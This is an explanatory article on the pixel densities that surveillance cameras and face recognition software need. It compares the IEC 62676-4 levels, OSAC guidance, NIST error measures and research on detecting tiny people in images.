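# How many pixels automated systems need to detect and recognise people in surveillance video

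## What do pixel density and face size measure?

Automated video surveillance uses software to find people in camera footage, describe them and, in some systems, match their faces with stored photographs. The software works only from pixels, the small elements of brightness and colour that make up a digital image, so its results depend heavily on how many pixels cover the person and the face. Camera installers, face recognition laboratories and aerial surveyors each measure this in their own unit, but the units are based on the same geometry and can be converted into one another.

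Suppose a Full HD camera, which produces images 1920 pixels wide, films an entrance hall, and its image covers a width of 8 m at the distance where people walk. Each metre at that distance then spans 1920 / 8 = 240 pixels. A face 16 cm wide spans about 38 pixels, or 2% of the image's width. An adult's pupils are about 6.3 cm apart, which is about 15 pixels in the image.

### Units and conversions

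The figure of 240 is the pixel density, the number of image pixels across one metre of the scene at the subject's distance, in pixels per metre (px/m). American installers often use pixels per foot, and 240 px/m is about 73 pixels per foot. Density depends on the subject's distance as well as the camera. A lens with a horizontal viewing angle θ covers a width of 2d·tan(θ/2) at distance d, so doubling the distance halves the density. A 90° lens at 4 m and a 30° lens at 15 m both cover a width of about 8 m, so with a sensor 1,920 pixels wide, both give about 240 px/m.

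Aerial surveyors use the inverse. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller GSD means more detail. Face recognition researchers start from the face itself and count either its width in pixels or the inter-pupillary distance (IPD), the number of pixels between the centres of the two pupils. The conversions are:

- pixel density = image width in pixels / scene width in metres
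- GSD in metres = 1 / pixel density
- face width in pixels = 0.16 × pixel density
- IPD in pixels = 0.063 × pixel density

| Pixel density (px/m) | GSD (mm) | Face width (px) | IPD (px) | Scene width that 1920 pixels cover (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |
| 125 | 8 | 20 | 7.9 | 15.4 |
| 250 | 4 | 40 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| 500 | 2 | 80 | 31.5 | 3.8 |
| 1000 | 1 | 160 | 63 | 1.9 |
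| 1500 | 0.67 | 240 | 94.5 | 1.3 |

Both constants are averages. The 16 cm face width is a surveillance industry convention, which the camera maker Axis sets out in *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide to the international standard that sorts pixel densities into classes of visible detail. The 6.3 cm distance between the pupils comes from a survey of 3,976 US Army personnel, in which Dodgson found a mean of 63.36 mm. *The Reliability, Validity, and Normative Data of Interpupillary Distance and Pupil Diameter*, an eye-tracking study, cites the survey and repeats Dodgson's warning that a single mean is inaccurate when sex, age and ethnicity are taken into account. Zehra, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *The Interpupillary Distance Differs Between Ethnicities and Associates with Horizontal Strabismus Patterns*, pooled 243 studies of 128,100 people and found group means from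 59.5 mm among Inuit to 69.9 mm among West Africans, with men 2.0 to 3.3 mm above women of the same group. In the entrance hall, those group means correspond to 14 to 17 pixels. This variation matters little when planning a camera, but it means that an IPD measured in an image gives the pixel density only to within about 10%.

According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise small faces, IPD is the common way to state the resolution of a face. Anyone can measure it from the image without knowing the lens or the distance. However, *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (Li, Flynn and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, notes that some papers measure between the pupils and others between the inner or outer corners of the eyes, which gives incompatible numbers. The IPD also shrinks when the head turns. At 45° to the camera, the 15 pixels become about 11, although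 the pixel density in the hall has not changed.

### From detecting a person to naming one

A face 38 pixels wide can be ample for one task and too small for another. The easiest task is detecting a person, which means finding whether someone is present and where they are in the image. The software can use the whole body for this. An adult 1.7 m tall is about 400 pixels high at 240 px/m, and still 43 pixels high at 25 px/m, where the face is only 4 pixels wide. Detecting a face is harder because the software has only the small area of the head to distinguish it from other roundish, skin-coloured things.

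The next task is classifying an attribute, such as sex, approximate age, coat colour or the presence of glasses. A coat's colour remains visible at pixel densities too low to show the frame of a pair of glasses, so a pixel requirement for "attributes" means little unless the attribute is named.

The last two tasks concern identity. Verification (1:1) compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification (1:N) searches for one face, the probe, in a gallery of N known people. Both use the same steps, which Li and colleagues list as detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching. Alignment software locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the face to a standard position. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two images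 of one person and different for images of two people. Every step is harder with small faces. A landmark error of 2 pixels is 2% of the width of a 100-pixel face but 5% of the width of a 38-pixel one, so the network receives a small face that is slightly crooked as well as poor in detail.

Identification is harder than verification because it compares a stranger's probe with N enrolled people, any of whom the stranger might resemble. The error rates of the comparison determine how much harder it is.

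### Error measures and the decision threshold

Recognition software returns a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold at or above which a score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. No setting removes both kinds of error, so an accuracy figure is incomplete unless it comes with the threshold or the resulting false match rate.

Detectors also produce confidence scores, but the usual measure of their accuracy, average precision (AP), covers all thresholds at once. The evaluator ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and, each time the list reaches a person not yet found, records the share of boxes so far that were right. AP averages those shares over all the people in the images, with zero for anyone the detector missed. A box usually counts as right if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the area that the two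 cover together. The same position error reduces this overlap more for small boxes. If a box is one pixel too far right and one too low, the overlap is 91% for a box 40 pixels square but only 39% for one 4 pixels square, which therefore counts as wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AP | How many objects a detector finds, combined with how many of its detections are right | Four people, five boxes in order of confidence: right, right, wrong, right, wrong. (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 69% |
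| False match rate (FMR) | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted, in 1:1 comparison | 100 of 1,000,000 pairs: 0.01% |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Same-person pairs wrongly rejected, in 1:1 comparison | 30 of 1,000 pairs: 3% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people not in the gallery that return a false match | 10 of 1,000 searches: 1% |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for enrolled people that miss them | 50 of 1,000 searches: 5% |
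| Rank-1 accuracy | Searches for enrolled people with the correct person as top candidate | 970 of 1,000 searches: 97% |

The last two rows can describe the same 1,000 searches. In 30 of them the correct person was not the top candidate. In another 20 the correct person came top but scored below the threshold, so the system reported nothing. Rank-1 accuracy counts those 20 as successes and ignores searches for people who are not in the gallery, which are nearly all searches in a street or a shop. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in little more than 0.1% of searches with good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people. When the threshold allowed only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery to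 return anyone, the two best missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and the rest missed more.

The same report gives the link between the 1:1 and 1:N measures, for a system that runs N independent comparisons:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At an FMR of 0.01%, FPIR is 9.5% with a gallery of 1,000 and 63% with a gallery of 10,000. Some products organise the gallery differently or adjust their scores to its size, so the formula is only a guide for them.

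Counting hits and misses is more complicated in video because one person appears in many frames. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a clip in which the software loses a woman named Marcia and finds her again, and so runs three searches. Her scores are 1.626, 2.798 and 4.498. At a threshold of 4.0, the third search succeeds, and NIST counts the clip as a hit because one successful search is enough. At 4.5, the clip is a miss. At 3.0, it is still a hit, but the first search also returns a woman named Mary, with a score of 3.142, so an operator watching live alerts would see two names for one person.

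Grother and colleagues also note that both error rates at a fixed threshold generally change when image properties change. In one of its tests, NIST took the threshold that had given an FMR of 0.00003 on mugshots and used it for every other comparison, which is a sensible way to compare groups of images under equal conditions. But an operator who sets the threshold on sharp portraits and then searches with 38-pixel faces cannot assume that either error rate still holds. The FNIR in these tests also includes searches that fail because the software never finds the face or rejects it as too poor.

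### Pixels sampled and detail resolved

All the units above count samples, and a sample is not the same as a visible detail. *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) defines pixel-limited resolution by whether the images of two points of light land on different pixels. Everything within one pixel merges into a single reading. This rule overstates what a camera can resolve, since two neighbouring bright pixels look the same as one wide bright spot unless there is a darker pixel between them. At 240 px/m a pixel covers 4.2 mm, so the finest pattern the camera can record has light and dark stripes of that width. The 38 pixels across the face can therefore show at most 19 pairs of stripes in a single frame, and most real images show fewer.

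Part of the loss occurs in the lens. *Computational Imaging Through Atmospheric Turbulence* (2024) explains that a lens of finite width spreads each point of light into a small disc, even with perfect focus and still air. For green light at f/8, the disc is about 11 micrometres across and spans about four pixels on a sensor with 2.5-micrometre pixels. At f/2 it shrinks to roughly one pixel. Poor focus enlarges the disc.

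Over long distances, the air limits detail more than the lens does. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) addresses the same problem in telephoto pictures of birds, and distinguishes the number of sensor pixels on the target from the number of independent elements that the optical path delivers. Turbulence limits the second number to an angle of λ/r₀, where λ is the wavelength and r₀, the Fried parameter, is (0.423 k² Cₙ² L)^(−3/5), with k = 2π/λ, L the distance and Cₙ² the strength of the turbulence. A wider lens does not change this limit. For green light and a Cₙ² of 10⁻¹⁴ m^(−2/3), a moderate value near the ground, the smallest resolvable element on the subject is 3.5 mm wide at 300 m, and about 45 of them fit across a face. At 1,000 m the element is 24 mm wide and fewer than seven fit across the face, even if a long lens has put 200 pixels on it.

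Movement blurs detail at any range. A person who walks across the view at 1.4 m/s moves 28 mm during a 1/50 s exposure, which at 240 px/m smears the face over nearly 7 pixels, almost half the distance between the pupils. A 1/250 s exposure cuts the smear to little more than one pixel but admits a fifth of the light, which makes the picture noisy in a dim hall. Compression then removes more detail. The webcam pictures in NIST's tests measure 240 by 240 pixels, and Grother and colleagues put their file sizes at 4 to 7 kilobytes, or 0.5 to 1 bit per pixel, compared with 24 bits for an uncompressed colour pixel.

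Lighting can make a face with more pixels show less detail than a face with fewer. *PPF vs Lighting Variances*, an article by IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment, compares two parts of one 10-megapixel picture. Faces in the evenly lit part show more detail than faces under an awning, although the awning area has more pixels per foot. IPVM judged a single marketing image by eye, so the comparison shows only that this can happen. IPVM expects it to be more common with high-resolution cameras, because buyers tend to spread the extra pixels over a wider area, where the light varies more. Axis, which uses pixel density to sell cameras, describes the pixel density model as simplified. It says that a site that meets the guideline may still fail to show what the operator needs, while a site below it may succeed.

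Interpolation adds pixels to an image without adding information. Many recognition networks accept only images of a fixed size, commonly 112 by 112 pixels, so software enlarges the 38-pixel face about threefold by computing new pixels from their neighbours. Digital zoom does the same, so a face's width in an enlarged image does not show how much detail the camera captured.

Two faces of equal width can differ greatly in detail. A studio portrait might show a face 380 pixels wide, with each point blurred over 3 pixels by the lens. Shrunk tenfold, the face is 38 pixels wide, the blur is a third of a pixel, and each new pixel averages a hundred old ones, which removes most of the noise. A ceiling camera might capture a face at 38 pixels with the same 3-pixel blur. That blur leaves perhaps 13 distinct elements across the face, and the noise has not been averaged away. Li and colleagues show the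 same effect with a real example, a blurred face of 110 by 90 pixels that they class as high in resolution and low in quality. They also report an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who compared small faces straight from the camera with larger faces that software had reduced, and concluded that the reduced ones are a poor substitute. Many published accuracy figures for small faces nevertheless come from reduced images, because they are far easier to produce in quantity.

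## How many pixels do surveillance and forensic standards call for?

In 2014, the main international standard for surveillance cameras set a density of 250 px/m for identifying a person, which the entrance hall camera almost reaches. The 2025 edition sets 1500 px/m for the same task, and US forensic guidance for live face recognition starts at about 1000 px/m. The figures differ partly because they are meant for different viewers and tasks, and partly because the older ones come from analogue television.

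### Line pairs and screen height

John Johnson, a US Army researcher at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, published the first widely used rule of this kind in 1958. His observers looked through night-vision equipment at scale models of military vehicles and a soldier. Johnson found the finest pattern of dark and light bars they could resolve at the target's contrast, and counted how many line pairs (one dark bar and one light) fit across the target's smaller dimension. Observers succeeded about half the time with 1 line pair for detecting a target, 4 for recognising its class, and 6.4 for identifying its type.

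A line pair needs at least two pixels, so for a standing person about 0.5 m wide, the Johnson criteria give 4 px/m for detection, 16 px/m for recognition and 26 px/m for identification. These densities are low (at 26 px/m a face is 4 pixels wide) because the tasks were easy by surveillance standards. Identification meant telling one model of tank from another.

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) adopted a similar series of tasks, with a measure that installers could check by eye. *Solving operational tasks in the design of video surveillance systems*, by Bahniuk, Terletskyi and colleagues, traces this approach to British guidance of the late 1980s. Installers set up cameras with a test mannequin, and a camera suited a task if the mannequin filled enough of the picture's height: 10% for detection, 50% for recognition and 100% to 150% for identification. At 150%, the person no longer fits in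 the picture. Later British rules added monitoring at 5%, observation at 25% and inspection at 400%.

Such percentages work only if all cameras have about the same number of lines. PAL, the European analogue format, has 576 lines when digitised and the American NTSC has 480, so the NTSC percentages for observation, recognition and identification were 1.2 times the PAL ones, at 30%, 60% and 120%. Digital cameras vary much more in their number of lines. At 250 px/m, a person 1.7 m tall is 425 pixels high, which is 74% of the height of a PAL picture, 39% of a Full HD picture and 20% of a 4K one. The European standard EN 50132-7, which Bahniuk and colleagues date to 2013, therefore introduced pixel density as an alternative.

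### The 2014 levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covered pixel density in its own standard, IEC 62676-4, in 2014. The foreword of the second edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), lists the first edition's six densities. The middle four became known as DORI, for detection, observation, recognition and identification. Their meanings in the table come from Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026), and those of the other two come from Bahniuk and colleagues.

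| 2014 level | Share of PAL picture height | Density (px/m) | Face width (px) | What a viewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 5% | 12.5 | 2 | Watch a crowd |
| Detection | 10% | 25 | 4 | Tell whether anyone is present |
| Observation | 25% | 62.5 | 10 | Count people and see details such as distinctive clothing |
| Recognition | 50% | 125 | 20 | Tell whether this is someone they have seen before |
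| Identification | 100% | 250 | 40 | Identify an individual |
| Inspection | 400% | 1000 | 160 | Identify an individual beyond doubt |

Every density is exactly 2.5 times the PAL percentage, so the committee apparently converted the analogue rule into pixels without measuring again what viewers can see. The committee behind the Australian standard AS 4806 started from the same rule of thumb but chose a factor of 3.5, which is 40% higher. In the comparison by Bahniuk and colleagues, that standard has 175 px/m for recognition and 350 px/m for identification. A person 1.65 m tall who fills all 576 lines of a PAL picture has 349 px/m, so the Australian figure fits a count of every line, while 250 px/m fits a count of about 410. The lower count is defensible because analogue recordings showed less detail than their number of lines suggests.

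Axis treats 40 pixels across the face as a minimum for identification. It recommends more to allow for poor light and for people who do not face the camera.

### The 2025 levels

The second edition, which IEC published in October 2025, has seven levels with new names. IEC defines each level as a purpose that a camera serves above a given pixel density. The definitions of the four lowest levels all refer to "objects and their movements" and differ only in the density. The table summarises the fuller descriptions in Axis's guide to the new edition.

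| 2025 level | Density (px/m) | Face width (px) | IPD (px) | What a viewer can do | 2014 name for this density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | 3 | 1.3 | Tell whether an object is moving | none |
| Outline | 40 | 6 | 2.5 | Outline an object and see its direction of movement | none |
| Discern | 80 | 13 | 5 | Tell people, vehicles and animals apart | none |
| Perceive | 125 | 20 | 7.9 | Follow objects and movements, without telling a person's sex or other characteristics | Recognition |
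| Characterise | 250 | 40 | 15.8 | Describe the type of person, gait and behaviour | Identification |
| Validate | 500 | 80 | 31.5 | Confirm a known person, trace actions, retrieve number plates | none |
| Scrutinise | 1500 | 240 | 94.5 | Establish identity with high certainty | none |

IEC groups the first three as low pixel density objects and the other four as high pixel density objects. Axis associates the low-density group with guarding perimeters and open ground.

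The 2014 and 2025 sets of descriptions share two densities, 125 and 250 px/m, but a viewer can do much less at each under the 2025 descriptions. At 125 px/m, a viewer could recognise an acquaintance in the 2014 set but cannot make out any personal characteristics in the 2025 set. At 250 px/m, a viewer could identify a stranger in the 2014 set but can only describe one in the 2025 set. The density needed to confirm a known person rose fourfold, from 125 to 500 px/m, and the density needed to establish identity rose sixfold, from 250 to 1500 px/m. The two sets also contradict each other, since distinctive clothing is visible at 62.5 px/m in the 2014 set but no characteristics are visible at 125 px/m in the 2025 set.

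A picture at 125 px/m shows as much as it did in 2014, so the committee's judgement must have changed. Axis lists a new conversion from cathode-ray to digital monitors among the revisions, which may explain part of the change. Bahniuk and colleagues point to terrorism and the development of artificial intelligence. Neither explanation is a measurement of what viewers can do at a given density. The IEC says its technical decisions express, as nearly as possible, "an international consensus of opinion", and its definitions give no error rate for any level. The levels are best read as planning conventions, and the 2025 set as the more cautious one.

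The higher levels require people to be closer to the camera. Bahniuk and colleagues calculated pixel densities for a camera with a 12 mm lens and a half-inch sensor. With 5 megapixels, it has 242 px/m at 20 m and 484 px/m at 10 m. By the same calculation, it reaches 1500 px/m only within about 3.2 m. A 30-megapixel sensor extends that to 7.9 m. Six times as many pixels give less than two and a half times the distance because the added pixels are spread over the picture's height as well as its width.

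Both the 2014 and 2025 terms are in use. In April 2026, Axis's site planning tool still had the 2014 levels built in, although users could enter a 2025 density, and a caption in Axis's guide to the 2014 edition used the 2025 word "validate". Some documents, including the study by Bahniuk and colleagues, cite an "IEC 62676-4:2024" with the same seven densities as the 2025 edition. This is probably the draft that IEC circulated for a vote in October 2024. "Identification" in a contract can therefore mean 250 or 1500 px/m, and a buyer can avoid the ambiguity by stating the density.

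### Tests of an installed camera

An installer can calculate pixel density from the lens and the distance, but this won't show poor focus or heavy compression, so the IEC standard includes tests of the finished system. IEC's marked-up comparison of the standard's two editions shows that the first still had a diagram of minimum sizes on a PAL screen and a single A3 test target. The second replaces the target with a set of charts.

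An installer places a chart at the subject's distance and inspects the picture. According to *Test Chart*, a guide from the camera maker MOBOTIX, the charts for low pixel densities carry star patterns of black and white fields. If a viewer can clearly distinguish the outer fields of star 1, the camera reaches "discern". Star 2 tests for "outline" and star 3 for "overview". The chart also shows the effects of blur and compression, which merge the fields into grey.

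Another annex describes a test in which an auditor shows the camera faces selected from a control sheet. An observer in the control room tries to tell which faces they are, first from the live picture and then from the recording, which can have poorer image quality. The auditor and observer both keep logs for scoring. A parallel procedure uses vehicle number plates. A third annex covers detection, including moving and camouflaged targets, a response time, and rules on false and nuisance alarms.

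In the chart and head tests a person judges the picture, and the densities also assume a human viewer. In both guides, Axis states that the levels apply where human operators interpret the video, and that other definitions apply to video analytics and other software. It also warns that what an operator can see depends on the monitor. If the entrance hall appears in one tile of a four-by-four grid on a Full HD screen, the tile is 480 pixels wide and the operator sees 60 px/m, just below the 2014 level for observation. Recognition software that reads the camera's full stream still receives 240 px/m. The levels can therefore overstate what an operator sees in daily use, and they do not measure what software can do with the same picture.

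### Guidance for face recognition

Guidance for face recognition software gives resolution as the number of pixels between the eyes. The most specific figure for live video is in *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a US body that drafts guidance for forensic work. The framework covers systems that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert an operator, who decides what to do. It notes that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. The lower end may be enough under ideal conditions, and worse conditions may need more.

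OSAC assumes that the eyes are 64 mm apart, so 64 pixels between them correspond to 1000 px/m and 128 pixels to 2000 px/m. The lower bound is four times the 2014 identification level and equal to the 2014 inspection level. A Full HD camera covers a width of 1.92 m at the lower bound and 0.96 m at the upper. OSAC estimates that such a camera can handle three to five people side by side. Even at the lower bound, five people would have 38 cm each, less than the width of most adults' shoulders, so three is more realistic. OSAC also recommends mounting cameras 1.83 to 2.44 m high, where they capture faces nearly from the front, and placing something near the camera that draws people's gaze.

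Software vendors publish their own figures. Neurotechnology's *Technical Specifications and Usage Recommendations* recommends at least 32 pixels between the eyes for its VeriLook algorithm, and 64 or more for better results. It adds that enlarging a small face does not meet the recommendation.

Identity photographs have separate standards, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC. ISO/IEC 19794-5 specifies how a face photograph should look so that it suits both human verification and automated recognition (ISO/IEC, 2005). Its successor, ISO/IEC 39794-5:2019, refines and extends the specification and will apply to electronic passports from 2030, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025).

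Research papers often cite these standards for a minimum interpupillary distance (IPD) in pixels. *Peepers & Pixels* uses a scale by Peng and colleagues that sets the border between high and low resolution at an IPD of 50 pixels, in accordance with ISO/IEC 19794-5:2005, and divides low resolution further at 25 and 13 pixels. On this scale, the 2014 identification level, with an IPD of about 16 pixels, is "moderately low resolution", and the recognition level, with about 8, is "very low".

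Peng and colleagues attribute the 25-pixel minimum for CCTV to EN 50132-7. This is hard to reconcile with the identification density of 250 px/m that Bahniuk and colleagues give for that standard, since 25 pixels between the pupils takes about 400 px/m. The figure may be left over from the analogue rules. A person 1.7 m tall who fills 100% to 150% of the height of a PAL picture has 339 to 508 px/m, or 21 to 32 pixels between the pupils, a range that includes 25. Either way, the attribution is weak support for a claim that surveillance standards require 25 pixels.

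A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, covers image quality. The University of Reading's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* explains that quality here means how useful an image is for automated recognition, so a sharp, well-lit photograph can still be poor if the head is turned or the mouth is open. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), includes inter-eye distance among many measures, such as sharpness, even lighting, compression artefacts and closed eyes. Yang and colleagues test software that computes such measures, and they evaluate inter-eye distance and resolution separately. They test resolution on 8,000 images with artificial blur and 1,772 with blur from air turbulence.

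The next table puts the figures on one scale, with an average eye distance of 63 mm and densities rounded to two significant figures.

| Density (px/m) | IPD (px) | Source of the figure | Scene width that 1920 pixels cover (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8 | IEC 2014 recognition; IEC 2025 perceive | 15.4 |
| 250 | 16 | IEC 2014 identification; IEC 2025 characterise | 7.7 |
| 400 | 25 | Minimum attributed to EN 50132-7 | 4.8 |
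| 500 | 32 | IEC 2025 validate; minimum of Neurotechnology | 3.8 |
| 790 | 50 | Border of low resolution attributed to ISO/IEC 19794-5:2005 | 2.4 |
| 1000 | 64 | Lower bound of OSAC; IEC 2014 inspection | 1.9 |
| 1500 | 95 | IEC 2025 scrutinise | 1.3 |
| 2000 | 128 | Upper bound of OSAC | 0.96 |

### Why the figures differ

Software may need a smaller face than a person does, although the fourfold gap between 250 and 1000 px/m could suggest the opposite. In the available comparison, *Peepers & Pixels*, a recognition network was right more often with 10 pixels between the pupils than untrained people were with 30, but the images were digitally shrunk mugshots.

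Differences between the tasks also explain part of the gap. A person who reviews footage of a theft usually has one incident, several seconds of video and a few possible suspects. Build, walk and clothing help, and a colleague or local police officer may already know the suspect. This situation fits the 2014 description of recognition, which is telling whether the viewer has seen someone before. A live system uses only the face, and compares every passer-by with a watchlist. If 10,000 people pass in a day and one search in a thousand returns a false match, the operator receives about ten false alerts. An agency that wants few false alerts must set a strict match threshold, and poor images of people on the watchlist will often fall below it.

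The figures also serve different purposes. IEC's 2014 densities are minimums for planning a camera, while OSAC describes a range in which systems work better, with a margin for poor conditions. The border of 50 pixels comes from a standard for identity photographs, whose subjects stand still in front of the lens. A photographer can easily take a passport portrait with more pixels, and the portrait will serve as the reference for years of comparisons. For a surveillance camera, each added pixel per metre reduces coverage. Filming the 8 m entrance hall at 1000 px/m takes five Full HD cameras side by side. A single 8K camera, whose image is 7,680 pixels wide, falls just short of the 8,000 needed.

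The 2025 edition has brought the two traditions closer. IEC's "validate" level is nearly the same as Neurotechnology's minimum, and its "scrutinise" level falls within OSAC's range, although IEC's levels still describe what a human viewer can do. A given product may still not work at those densities. OSAC considers the best eye distance very dependent on the algorithm, and advises agencies to ask the vendor for its requirement and then test the system in the conditions where they will use it.

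## How few pixels are enough to detect and describe a person or a face?

Detection software can find people at pixel densities below most of the IEC's levels. Detectors now find many people who are only 15 to 40 pixels tall. For a standing adult, that is about 9 to 22 px/m, with a face 1 to 4 pixels wide. Finding the face takes a higher density, as does describing the person beyond a few large features such as the colour of a coat.

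### What a detector does with a tiny person

A detector is a neural network that converts an image into a series of grids, or feature maps. Each cell of a grid holds numbers that summarise a patch of the image, and later grids are coarser. The stride is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells. The adult in the entrance hall, about 400 pixels tall, spans 25 cells at a stride of 16. A person 16 pixels tall and 5 wide falls into a single cell and fills less than a third of it, so the cell mostly summarises background. At a stride of 32, the person fills less than a tenth of the cell.

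Designers cannot leave out the coarse layers, because the network relies mostly on them to tell a person from a post. A cell in an early, fine layer depends on a small patch of the image and responds to almost any edge. A feature pyramid combines the fine and coarse layers. The network enlarges its coarse maps step by step and adds them to the finer ones, then searches for small objects on the fine maps and large objects on the coarse ones.

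The stride of a detector's finest feature map makes a large difference to how well it finds small people. *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) introduced TinyPerson, a set of seaside images in which most people measure under 20 pixels. In the paper's tests, reducing the stride of the finest map from 8 to 4 in one detector, RetinaNet, raised its AP for the smallest people from 31% to 41%.

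Adding the maps together mixes conflicting training signals, according to *SSPNet* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2021). A tiny person matches no object size in the coarse layers, so training treats that spot as background there and as a person in the fine layers. Hong and colleagues had the network learn which parts of a coarse map to pass down, and AP on TinyPerson rose from 57.1% to 59.1%.

Many transformer detectors, a newer type, leave out the finest feature map to save computation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection*, point out that an object with a short side of 4 pixels or less can shrink to nearly one point even at a stride of 4. Adding the finest map back unprocessed lowered AP on aerial images from 32.1% to 31.1%, because its many responses to background texture obscured the small objects. Blending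 it with the next coarser map before adding it raised AP to 32.7%, and their complete method reached 33.5%.

Dividing an image into smaller patches improves detection less and less as the patches approach the size of the object. *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows* (2026) reports a test of the transformer detector DINO on aerial images whose objects average 12.8 pixels. DINO's average precision (AP) was 20.1% with patches of 32 pixels, 22.3% with patches of 16 and 22.8% with patches of 8.

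### Larger inputs, tiles and context

Enlarging the image before detection gives each person more cells, although it adds no detail. Yu and colleagues measured the benefit on CityPersons, a set of street-level photographs. They shrank the images fourfold and trained the same type of detector on each version. The table gives the miss rate, the share of people missed when the detector may raise only a few false alarms per image. Size is the square root of the area of the box around the person.

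| Size in the original (px) | Miss rate | Size after shrinking (px) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–32 | 56% | 2–8 | 94% |
| 32–48 | 24% | 8–12 | 73% |
| 48–80 | 9% | 12–20 | 49% |
| 80–128 | 7% | 20–32 | 24% |

Over the first three rows together, the miss rate rose from 36% to 75%. When Yu and colleagues enlarged the shrunken images threefold and retrained the network, the rate fell to 45%. Enlargement recovered about three quarters of the loss without restoring any detail, so most of the loss came from the way the network handles small objects.

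The same enlargement barely helped on TinyPerson, where the miss rate fell from 86% to 83%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the wide backgrounds, in which a tiny person is easily confused with something else. They also note that video compression blurs tiny people into their surroundings. Both problems are milder in shrunken street photographs, which make small people look easier to find than they are in real footage.

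Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, repeated the comparison with current detectors on VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese cities. A small detector, YOLOv10s, scored an AP of 33.7% when they trained and ran it at 1280 pixels, 38.5% at 2048 and 39.5% at 2560. A typical VisDrone image is about 1360 pixels long, so the two larger sizes exceed its own resolution. Running the version trained at 2560 pixels at 3072 added only 0.1 points. Raising the resolution also helped more than using a larger network. YOLOv10s at 2048 pixels beat the larger YOLOv10m at 1280 by 1.7 points with slightly less computation.

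The usual alternative is tiling, in which the software cuts the image into overlapping tiles, runs the detector on each and merges the boxes. Becker and colleagues found that one pass over the whole image at 2048 pixels beat a 1280-pixel pass with tiles by 1.8 to 3.1 points on held-out test images, for every detector they could train at the higher resolution. Tiling does worse partly because one tile may contain a whole person and its neighbour only a part. If the two boxes overlap too little, the software keeps both and counts one person twice.

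Becker and colleagues wrote a method for merging predictions that gives less weight to those near a tile's edge. With it, adding tiles to the 2048-pixel pass gained another 1.1 to 1.5 points on the test images. For the five detectors whose results they broke down by object size, almost all of the gain was on objects under 16 pixels. Tiles helped much more on DOTA, a set of aerial images several thousand pixels wide that were too large to train on whole, where they beat the best single pass by 4.3 to 5.6 points. Tiling is therefore most useful for the smallest people and when the full image does not fit into memory.

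Most of an aerial image is empty road and roof, so a detector can also reserve small patches for the areas that need them. *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (Islam, 2026) uses patches of 16 pixels where a simple filter finds something small that stands out from its surroundings, and patches of 32 or 64 pixels elsewhere. A second test avoids using the smallest patches on painted road markings, which it can tell apart because a stripe varies in only one direction, while a vehicle or a person varies in two. With 40% of the patches, the detector had an AP of 44.6% on VisDrone, compared with 48.4% with all of them.

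Detectors also use pixels outside the target. At 25 px/m, a face is 4 pixels wide and about 5 high, or some 20 pixels in all. A square that includes the hair and shoulders is about 11 pixels wide and contains six times as many. The outline of a head and shoulders is easier to distinguish from other objects than 20 skin-coloured pixels. According to Yu and colleagues, Hu and Ramanan found such context crucial for detecting tiny faces and used templates that cover a very large area around the face. Hong and colleagues' network likewise gathers information at several distances around each point. However, surroundings typical of people may trigger a detection where there is nobody, for instance at a coat on a chair.

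### Detection scores for people

TinyPerson contains 1,610 images from high-resolution internet videos, with 72,651 hand-drawn boxes, and groups people by size. The next table converts the size bands into pixel densities for a standing adult 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide. The conversion is approximate because many of the people are swimming or lying down. The 2019 scores are from Yu and colleagues, who used Faster R-CNN, the standard detector at the time. The 2021 scores are from Hong and colleagues, who used their improved version, SSPNet. Both sets of scores use the usual half-overlap rule.

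| Size band (px) | Height of a standing adult (px) | Density (px/m) | Face width (px) | AP, 2019 | AP, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 4–15 | 2–9 | 0.3–1.4 | 29% | 48% |
| 8–12 | 15–22 | 9–13 | 1.4–2.1 | 48% | 62% |
| 12–20 | 22–37 | 13–22 | 2.1–3.5 | 53% | 66% |
| 20–32 | 37–59 | 22–35 | 3.5–5.6 | 57% | 71% |

For all people of 2 to 20 pixels, AP rose from 43.6% to 59.1% between the two studies. Better training produced most of that rise. Hong and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on images at several scales, with artificial blur and rotation, and it reached 57.1% without their new modules. A related detector, Cascade R-CNN, reached 57.2% with the same training. Object size in the training images also matters. Yu and colleagues gained nothing from pre-training on ordinary photographs, but they gained almost 4 points after shrinking those photographs until the objects in them matched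 the sizes in TinyPerson.

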